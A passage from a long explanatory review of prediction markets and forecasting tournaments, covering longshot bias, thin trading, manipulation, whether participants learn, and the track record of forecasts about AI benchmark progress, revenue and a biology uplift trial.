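Researchers disagree about the cause. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small chances. Bartlett's *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026) found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". That resembles the national security officials' tendency to believe the statements put to them. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) offers a less psychological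 explanation for Polymarket. The gap between buying and selling prices there is very wide for the cheapest contracts, probably because few people are willing to offer them. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows with a theoretical model that fees can also produce a form of the bias.

The bias varies between markets and over time. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research that found none on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange that charged no fees. On Kalshi, the bias was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

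#### Thin trading

Prices should be less reliable when few people trade, and some evidence supports this. Kalshi opened markets on 24 House of Representatives races six days before the 2024 election, and traders put only $236,000 into them. Crane and Strumpf found that the polling model FiveThirtyEight was more accurate than these markets, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The Good Judgment Project's markets without an automated program were also least accurate on questions with few traders.

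But more trading does not reliably make a market more accurate. Asterisk analysed 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets on subjects that might be useful to people other than gamblers. Higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since. Bürgi and colleagues found the longshot bias at every level of trading volume, although it was strongest in the least traded fifth of contracts.

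This may be because, as Asterisk suggests, a few people making large bets can create a high volume without adding much knowledge. Popular subjects may also attract many poorly informed traders. The number of regular traders is a better guide to whether a price can be trusted than the total staked, but the websites display the total more prominently than anything about who is trading. Asterisk counted only a few dozen markets on AI and judged them too poor to guide decisions.

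#### Manipulation

Someone who wants to influence public opinion or policy might accept a loss on a trade to change the published probability. Dana and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter as evidence that such attempts usually fail and can even make prices more informative. When a manipulator pushes the price too high, informed traders can profit by betting against it, which attracts them to the market.

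This defence works only if informed traders are watching. In the automated market described earlier, a trader can move the price from 50% to 60% with $22 and, if the true chance is 50%, should expect to lose only $2. The false price then stands until someone else trades. On Kalshi's inflation market, buying a single contract for 32 cents would have raised the chance shown on the website from 28% to 32%. Moving it above 33% would have cost about $3,370, because a trader would first have had to buy every contract offered at 32 and 33 cents.

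In the largest suspected case of manipulation, one trader using several Polymarket accounts bet more than $30 million on Trump during the 2024 campaign. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation had probably raised the price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, when the trader's identity and motive became known. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 59.5% over the final month, 2.4 points above Kalshi's, but did not estimate how much of that gap this trader caused. Even if the trader caused all of it, the effect was small for such a large sum. But the gap would understate the effect if traders on Kalshi were copying Polymarket's price.

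## Do people become better forecasters by taking part in markets and tournaments?

There is little evidence that taking part in a market or tournament makes people better forecasters. In the Good Judgment Project, people who had already forecast for a year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. The project's crowd forecasts improved mainly because its staff identified the best forecasters and put them in teams. Market forecasts can also improve because traders who lose money have less influence.

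### Better prices without learning

In a hypothetical market, two traders bet against each other on a series of unrelated events, each with a 70% chance of happening. One always believes the chance is 70%, and the other always believes it is 50%. They start with equal money and size their bets to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. The price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each has, so it starts at 60%.

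If the first event happens, the better trader's money grows by a sixth and the other's shrinks by a sixth. If it doesn't, the better trader loses a quarter and the other gains a quarter. The table shows what happens if exactly 70% of the events occur.

| Events so far | Better trader's share of the money | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 69% | 64% |
| 20 | 84% | 67% |
| 50 | 98% | 70% |

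The price ends up correct although neither trader has learned anything. A plain average of their beliefs would have stayed at 60%, but a poll organiser could get a result similar to the market's by giving more weight to people with better records. In real markets this is less reliable, because losing traders can put in more money and new traders keep arriving.

### Traders on company markets

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets that Google, Ford and an unnamed company ran for their employees. Such markets have few traders and weak incentives, and some traders may want to push the price up or down. Despite some biases, the markets still forecast better than the alternatives, as Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) notes. More experienced traders and those with better records tended to bet against these biases. Cowgill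 and Zitzewitz suggest that the markets improved both because traders gained experience and because less skilled traders left.

That pattern alone can't show how much traders learned and how much the weaker ones quit, since experienced traders are those who chose to stay. If the worst half of each year's beginners quit within a month, the remaining traders would outperform the next year's beginners even if nobody had learned. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare each person's early trades with their later ones, and check whether those who quit had been doing worse than those who stayed.

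*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of Google's markets, raises a similar problem. It found that prices were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's shares were rising, and that new employees tended to take the optimistic side of trades. Employees may become more realistic as they see projects run late, but they could learn that at work without trading. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike, so an individual's record partly reflects their neighbours' views.

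The public exchange data described earlier fit the idea that poor traders have little influence. But the data from Kalshi's election markets cover only one campaign, and they don't show whether the people who traded most had improved or had always been good.

### A year of experience

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence on whether forecasters improve because it scored individuals over several years. From year 2 onwards, its researchers compared returning forecasters with new recruits and found that previous participation made no significant difference to accuracy.

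Returning forecasters showed no clear advantage, even though they had chosen to carry on and so were probably keener than average. The project had moved its best 2% into elite teams, but losing so few people would barely change the average of those who remained. The comparison involved only a few hundred people each year, so it could have missed a small benefit.

The researchers did find that forecasters became more accurate over each season, whether or not they had taken the training course. This improvement may not have come from learning either. Each season had a fixed end, so many of the questions still open in the final weeks were probably close to their deadlines and easier to forecast.

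The researchers also interpreted the link between frequent updating and accuracy as a benefit of practice, but updating can improve a forecaster's score on one question even if the forecaster learns nothing that helps with the next.

A more promising sign of learning comes from *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, which followed 743 people through the first two years. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have helped weaker reasoners catch up with the strongest, or the later questions may have depended more on luck. The correlations don't show that anyone's forecasts improved.

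### Finding people who are already good

The evidence that some people are consistently better than others is much stronger. After the first 25 questions had closed, the researchers identified the 100 most accurate forecasters and the 100 least accurate, who had tried an average of 15 questions each. The first group remained more accurate for the rest of the two years, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If the early differences had been luck, the gap would have disappeared.

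It is less clear how strongly a forecaster's accuracy in one year predicts their accuracy in the next. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives a correlation of 0.65 and reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Both figures come from *Superforecasting*, a popular book about the project. As described earlier, Atanasov and colleagues found much weaker correlations among ordinary forecasters, especially in markets.

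Even a correlation of 0.65 leaves a lot of room for luck. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. At that correlation, they should be about 1.6 standard deviations better the following year, and only about 27% of them should still be in the top 2%.

Before the results were known, experts disagreed about whether the superforecasters would fall back in this way. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that some expected the "lucky 'supers'" to regress soon towards the average, and others thought being called superforecasters would go to their heads. A more optimistic group thought they would benefit from working with equally able people.

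In *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the superforecasters became less accurate in year 2. Some of their original success must have been luck, so we would expect their accuracy to decline. Something about being a superforecaster probably made them better and offset that decline.

### Working in a team

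Teamwork may help people become better forecasters. In year 1, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of the three ways of working, then compared the groups at different stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Year 1 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
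| In a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

*Brier scores on the 0 to 2 scale, averaged here over the three training conditions; lower is better.*

Seeing other people's forecasts helped a little, and seeing the market price helps a trader in much the same way. Teams gained more, and their lead over people working alone grew from 0.04 in the first week to 0.08 in the last. Team members who commented more were also more accurate. But teams had received extra instruction in how to work together, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of simply putting people in a group.

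*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) estimates the effect of joining an elite team by comparing forecasters whose year 1 scores just earned them an invitation with those who just missed out. The two groups were almost equally accurate in year 1, so the comparison works much like a randomised experiment. In year 2, the invited forecasters scored 0.27 standard deviations better, about twice the gain from the training course. The estimate counts invitees who declined as if they had joined, so it probably understates the effect of joining.

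This result doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because people who joined an elite team also got the title, the training course and unusually good teammates, while those who missed out carried on alone or in ordinary teams, some without training. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams, and answering 95 questions in the year instead of 61. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged not knowing how well the superforecasters would have done without the title, and planned to test this.

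A better score in a team doesn't mean that its members have become better forecasters, because they may be using information their teammates found. The project usually kept people in the same condition from year to year, so its results don't show whether former team members would do better on their own. That may not matter to an employer who wants accurate forecasts, but it matters to an official who takes part for a year and then goes back to making predictions alone.

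### From one kind of question to another

Within the tournament, people who forecast well on one kind of question tended to forecast well on others. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* sorted questions by region, answer format and how long they stayed open, and found that a single underlying skill explained much of the variation. But all the questions were about politics and economics, and they stayed open for an average of 109 days, so success on them is weaker evidence that someone can predict technical progress or events decades away.

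In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) used two surveys to test whether superforecasters also reason better in general than regular forecasters and undergraduates. One problem described a disease that affects 1% of women screened and a test that detects 80% of cases but gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, about 8 with the disease and 95 without it would test positive, so a woman with a positive result has roughly an 8% chance of having the disease.

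| | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem above | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved a similar problem stated in numbers of people | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Chose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |

Superforecasters did at least as well as the other groups on every kind of task. They also drew clearer distinctions between phrases such as "almost impossible" and "almost certain". But when superforecasters got the probability problems wrong, their errors were generally about as large as those of other people who got them wrong.

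These results show that good forecasters tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning, but not that forecasting made them better at it. The superforecasters had taken the training course and worked in teams, while the regular forecasters had done neither. The project had also selected the superforecasters for their accuracy, which is linked to intelligence. None of the tasks involved a forecast that could later be scored, so the study did not test whether skill at geopolitical forecasting carries over to other subjects.

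### What each format teaches

A tournament gives people clearer information about their mistakes than a market does. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance and buys a contract for 40 cents. A false rumour pushes the price up to 55 cents, the trader sells, and the event never happens. The trader made 15 cents even though the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. A tournament forecaster who said 60% and never changed it would get a Brier score of 0.36 on the 0 to 1 scale, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%.

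Traders also get no feedback on many of their good judgements. Someone who correctly thinks an event has a 60% chance has no reason to trade if the price is already 60 cents. Because a trade shows only that someone thought the price was too high or too low, the Good Judgment Project could not calculate individual Brier scores for its traders. Market operators could provide this feedback by asking traders for a probability before each order, as Dana and colleagues did in their experiment, and later showing them their scores.

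Tournament feedback has its own faults. Forecasters often wait months for a result, and the score on a single question depends mostly on luck. In the Good Judgment Project, people who skipped a question received the average score of others in their group, so their overall score partly reflected other people's forecasts. The experiments on calibration practice also showed that more feedback doesn't guarantee learning.

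People therefore probably learn more from tournaments than from markets, but this conclusion rests more on the quality of the feedback than on evidence that people learn from it. A direct test would randomly assign people to trade in a market or state probabilities in a tournament for a year. Both groups would then forecast the same new questions alone, without seeing a price or anyone else's forecast. The test would have to include people who had dropped out, because otherwise the format that lost more of its weak forecasters would appear to have improved people's forecasting more.

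## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress?

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on standard tests, by a wide margin in 2021 and 2022. Their forecasts of test scores for 2025 were much more accurate. On some other questions, such as how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, their forecasts were too high.

### Test scores in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems). The deadlines were 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year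 in*.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate level) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising deliberately distorted images) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to almost double, but it rose sevenfold. They had given almost no chance to scores as high as the actual ones on MATH and MMLU. However, they slightly overestimated progress on the distorted images.

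The size of the MATH error depended on a single day. On 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, Google released the model that scored 50.3%. The previous record was about 7%, so if the release had come a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Even then, the forecasters would have underestimated later progress, because they didn't expect the record to pass 50% until 2025.

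Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could give. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this might explain why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range. He thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety used software without the limit, but gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% in 2026. The record reached that level in 2022.

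Steinhardt suspected, on informal evidence, that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. Steinhardt had thought the contest's forecasts for MATH too optimistic, and at least one person had called the benchmark pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Nobody had recorded the researchers' forecasts in advance, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the claim that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did. It also describes better evidence, from a survey that the research project AI Impacts ran in mid-2022. Machine-learning experts expected AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay, but a few months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write one.

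In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with other people's. The MATH record reached 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast (at the 41st percentile), and the MMLU record reached 86.4%, slightly above the median (at the 66th). The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus expected a little more progress and did slightly better overall. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month but again greatly underestimated MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July.

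These two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill. Both records came from versions of the same model, GPT-4, so anyone who correctly guessed how good OpenAI's next model would be could have done well on both. Some people also had inside information. One participant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had sat out the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before it was public.

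### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards both for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers put superforecasters and experts in teams together, hoping they would come to agree, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, they didn't.

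By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results. For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
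|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they too thought each result less likely than not. Their forecast for the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, would get a Brier score of 0.84 on the 0 to 1 scale. The superforecasters' would get 0.95, and a forecast of 50% would get 0.25.

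Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts' lead on AI did not extend to climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts expected more than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

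In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of machine learning. Steinhardt also points out that the AI experts were more likely to have heard about the jump on MATH, which happened around the time the first forecasts were due. In those first forecasts, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record would pass 55% by 2024, but they later raised their forecasts considerably.

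The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

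#### Milestones that arrive early

The Olympiad result should be read with more caution than the other three. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" at any time before then, but "no" only at the deadline. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and ten have happened by 2026. Someone who scores only the questions resolved by then will find that events rated 30% likely happened 100% of the time.

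*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows this effect in real data from Metaculus. Only 35 events, or 1.7% of the sample, had resolved before their scheduled dates, but including them visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasts looked. The tournament asked in which year AI would win Olympiad gold, so the question resolved in 2025 only because AI won gold that year. Questions about milestones that forecasters expected too soon may still be open, so those errors may not count against them yet. The MATH and MMLU questions don't have this problem, because they asked about a fixed year and would have resolved whatever happened.

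### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast how AI would develop by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were mostly AI Digest's newsletter readers or social media followers, and nearly three quarters said they had worked on or studied AI. They expected far faster progress than most people do, with half predicting that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

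| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

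*On RE-Bench, 1 is the score of human experts. Some respondents used lower starting scores for SWE-Bench Verified, because the survey's organisers updated the figures after it opened.*

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents expected scores on SWE-Bench Verified to rise by 16 percentage points, but they rose by 9. Some had expected a large rise because they thought companies train their models specifically for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly towards the maximum once they start rising. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points on Cybench, but the actual rise was 47. Some had not looked at the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

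People who expected human-level AI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, while the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth they expected (a factor of 3.4) to the true figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains around 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

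Leopold Aschenbrenner was even more optimistic, and his influential 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* overestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. It sketched revenue reaching a rate of about $100 billion a year. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* finds that AI systems met the essay's benchmark predictions but that revenue was well behind, at no more than about $60 billion on the most generous count in March 2026.

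The survey's respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Both sets of errors could come from people in the AI field misjudging how everyone else would respond to it, though they underestimated how much customers would buy and overestimated how much voters would worry.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in three categories. They gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The three forecasts score 0.26 on the 0 to 1 scale, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so the question about it could not be resolved.

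The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a similar survey, with outcomes due at the end of 2026.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

Forecasters clearly overestimated the results of a trial of AI's help with biology. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use the internet alone and others to use the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

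Before the results came in, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

| | Succeeded with the internet only | Succeeded with the internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
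| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Each group was so small that the differences could be due to chance.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the virologists mostly because they better estimated how rarely beginners would succeed, with or without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by about 8 percentage points and the virologists expected about 10, but AI made no detectable difference in the trial. The virologists' main mistake was thinking nearly a third of beginners would manage the work unaided, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is to learn. A superforecaster who starts from how often novices complete any difficult eight-week project would avoid that mistake without knowing much about viruses or AI.

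Forecasts about AI and biology have sometimes been too low as well. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI could help people. Neither result supports a simple correction, such as always raising or lowering forecasts about biological risk.

### The first results from the expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy researchers for new forecasts about once a month. It started with 339 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Most questions run for years, but a few have early results.

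| Question | Median expert forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming benchmark, in 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 |

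The programming forecast looks worst. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030. A reader points out in a comment below the report that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them, or 33%, while each of the four best earlier models had solved one. The expert forecast for 2026 amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. The forecast was still wrong, but a score based on so few problems can rise sharply with a single release.

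The question about software tasks uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The measure is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting record of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than experts did. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

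In August and September 2025, LEAP asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a median forecast of 60% by the end of 2040. A 60% forecast for something that happens is reasonably good, with a Brier score of 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale. The timing is more surprising, because if the chance had been equally high in every year, that forecast would imply only about a 7% chance by the end of November 2026, and less if the experts thought later years were more likely.

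All three results came earlier or higher than forecast, but the first results to appear are likely to do so. The Millennium question could only resolve this soon if AI succeeded. A benchmark record can exceed a forecast years before the deadline, but nobody can confirm that it fell short until the deadline arrives. A fair score for LEAP will have to include the questions on which nothing has happened yet.

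### Markets and crowd forecasts on AI

Public prediction markets and forecasting sites add little to this record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four platforms, published in October 2026. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the researchers found consistent errors in some high-stakes areas. Le warns that pooling different subjects can hide large differences between them, so good calibration across a million questions is weak evidence of good calibration on the small number about AI.

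One market on AI was too optimistic. *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* shows prices from the play-money site Manifold at some point before the question resolved. Traders gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or higher, and only 12% to the range from 40% to 45%. The market used AI Digest's figure of 40.7%. The survey's median forecast of 40%, made near the start of the year, was more accurate than these later prices. The market's creator had opened it because AI had already exceeded expectations, so the traders had probably reacted to rapid progress on the benchmark early in the year.

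On Metaculus, 293 people forecast the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026*. It resolved "no", but their forecasts can't be scored without the probabilities they gave. A user's note on the page mentions a result of 49%, eight points above AI Digest's figure. Forecasters who agreed about AI's ability could therefore have been right or wrong depending on which test results counted.

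Final forecasts can also make a crowd look better than it was. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question opened more than three years before it resolved, Metaculus users predicted the best score that would be reached by 2025. Their last forecast was 95%, and the result was 94.8%. By then almost every relevant result had been published, so the close match shows only that the forecasters had kept up with the news. A useful test would score the forecasts they made in 2021 and 2022.

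An earlier review of Metaculus's AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that its users had expected more progress than occurred. That is a reason not to assume from the MATH and MMLU forecasts alone that crowds always underestimate AI progress.

### Would wider ranges have been enough?

Forecasters can miss a result because their range is too narrow or centred in the wrong place. Calibration practice mostly teaches people to give wider ranges, so how much it could have helped with AI depends on which error forecasters made.

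Steinhardt saw two mistakes in the forecasts for MATH in 2024. The AI experts in the tournament had a median of 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 95%. Steinhardt gave the same chance to a score above 97.5% and credits practice at calibration for the difference, though this is one person's explanation of one forecast. The superforecasters' mistake was that their central estimates were too low.

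Wider ranges would have helped the superforecasters, but only to a limited extent. If their forecasts for the four AI results followed a bell curve, doubling each range's width would have raised the average probability they gave those results from 9.7% to about 25%.

| Result | Superforecasters' probability | With ranges twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 25% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 23% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 34% |
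| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 16% |

That average is about the same as the experts'. But however much the superforecasters had widened their forecasts, all four results would still have been above their central estimates. If central estimates are right, results should fall above and below them about equally often.

Very wide ranges would also have been less useful. In 2021, a forecaster with a central estimate of 12.7% for MATH who allowed for a score of 50% would have told a policymaker that, within a year, AI might barely improve or might overtake most people at contest mathematics. The evidence available at the time may have justified that much uncertainty. One commenter on Steinhardt's first report argued that so few people had tried to build systems for MATH that forecasters should have given more than a 5% chance to even a score of 80%.

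The 2025 survey's central estimates for benchmarks were mostly good, but its revenue forecast was off by a factor of almost two. The same forecasters would have needed different corrections for different questions over the same year.

### Choosing the past cases

The central estimates depend on the reference class, which for AI might be the slow change of earlier years or the recent trend. The median expert forecast for METR's measure was a rise from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours at the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) found that the length of task AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, 1.5 hours would become about 7.6 by the end of the year, more than twice the expert median. The expert forecast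 was for a different success rate, though, and the two rates need not improve at the same speed.

Extrapolating the recent trend doesn't always give the better forecast. It would have failed on MATH, where the record hardly moved between the summer of 2021 and the day it jumped to 50.3%. A commenter on Steinhardt's report suggested looking at how other benchmarks had behaved soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a language test, scores had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That is almost identical to what happened on MATH, but a forecaster would need to look at many benchmarks, including ones where scores rose little, to estimate a base rate.

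Benchmark trends also have to slow as scores approach the maximum. The respondents who expected SWE-Bench Verified scores to approach 90% relied on how quickly other benchmarks had saturated, and their forecasts were too high. For revenue, many said they had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which was reasonable given past growth, but revenue grew faster than that in 2025.

Hypermind's website may have encouraged people to forecast slow progress. A participant recalled that it displayed the current record beside each question, and suspected that this drew less informed forecasters towards that figure. A simple remedy would be to ask people for two forecasts, one based on the long-run rate of change and one on the past year, before they choose a final number. When the two are far apart, the final number depends mainly on which one the forecaster trusts, and others can then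 debate that choice directly.

### One mistake or many?

If twenty forecasts about AI all turn out too low, they could reflect a single mistake about how fast AI would improve that year, so they may not be twenty separate pieces of evidence of bias. Scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey tend to rise together, and Epoch AI suggests that this is because they partly measure the same underlying ability.

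The implied chance of all four AI results from the tournament depends on how closely the results were related. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were bad. If all four depended entirely on the pace of AI progress, they could all happen whenever the least likely one did, and the chance would be about 1 in 43. For the experts, the chance is 1 in 500 under the first assumption and 1 in 12 under the second. The true figures lie between these extremes, and the case against the superforecasters is much stronger than the case against the experts.

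There is a rough formula for how many independent questions a set of related ones is worth:

Equivalent number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between the errors on any two of them. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. This applies to successes too, so the good benchmark forecasts for 2025 may show only that people judged the pace of progress correctly that year, not that they can do so in general.

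Averaging reduces noise, which is probably why the tournament's median forecasts did much better overall than individuals' forecasts, but it does not correct a mistake that most forecasters share. If most of them assume that AI will improve slowly, the median forecast will also predict slow progress.

No known experiment has tested whether training improves forecasts about AI by comparing trained and untrained forecasters. The Good Judgment Project's course gives limited reason to expect that it would, because the course mainly reduced noise, while the biggest errors about AI have come from bias. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks despite their excellent records on other subjects. A course that taught people to compare several reference classes might do better.

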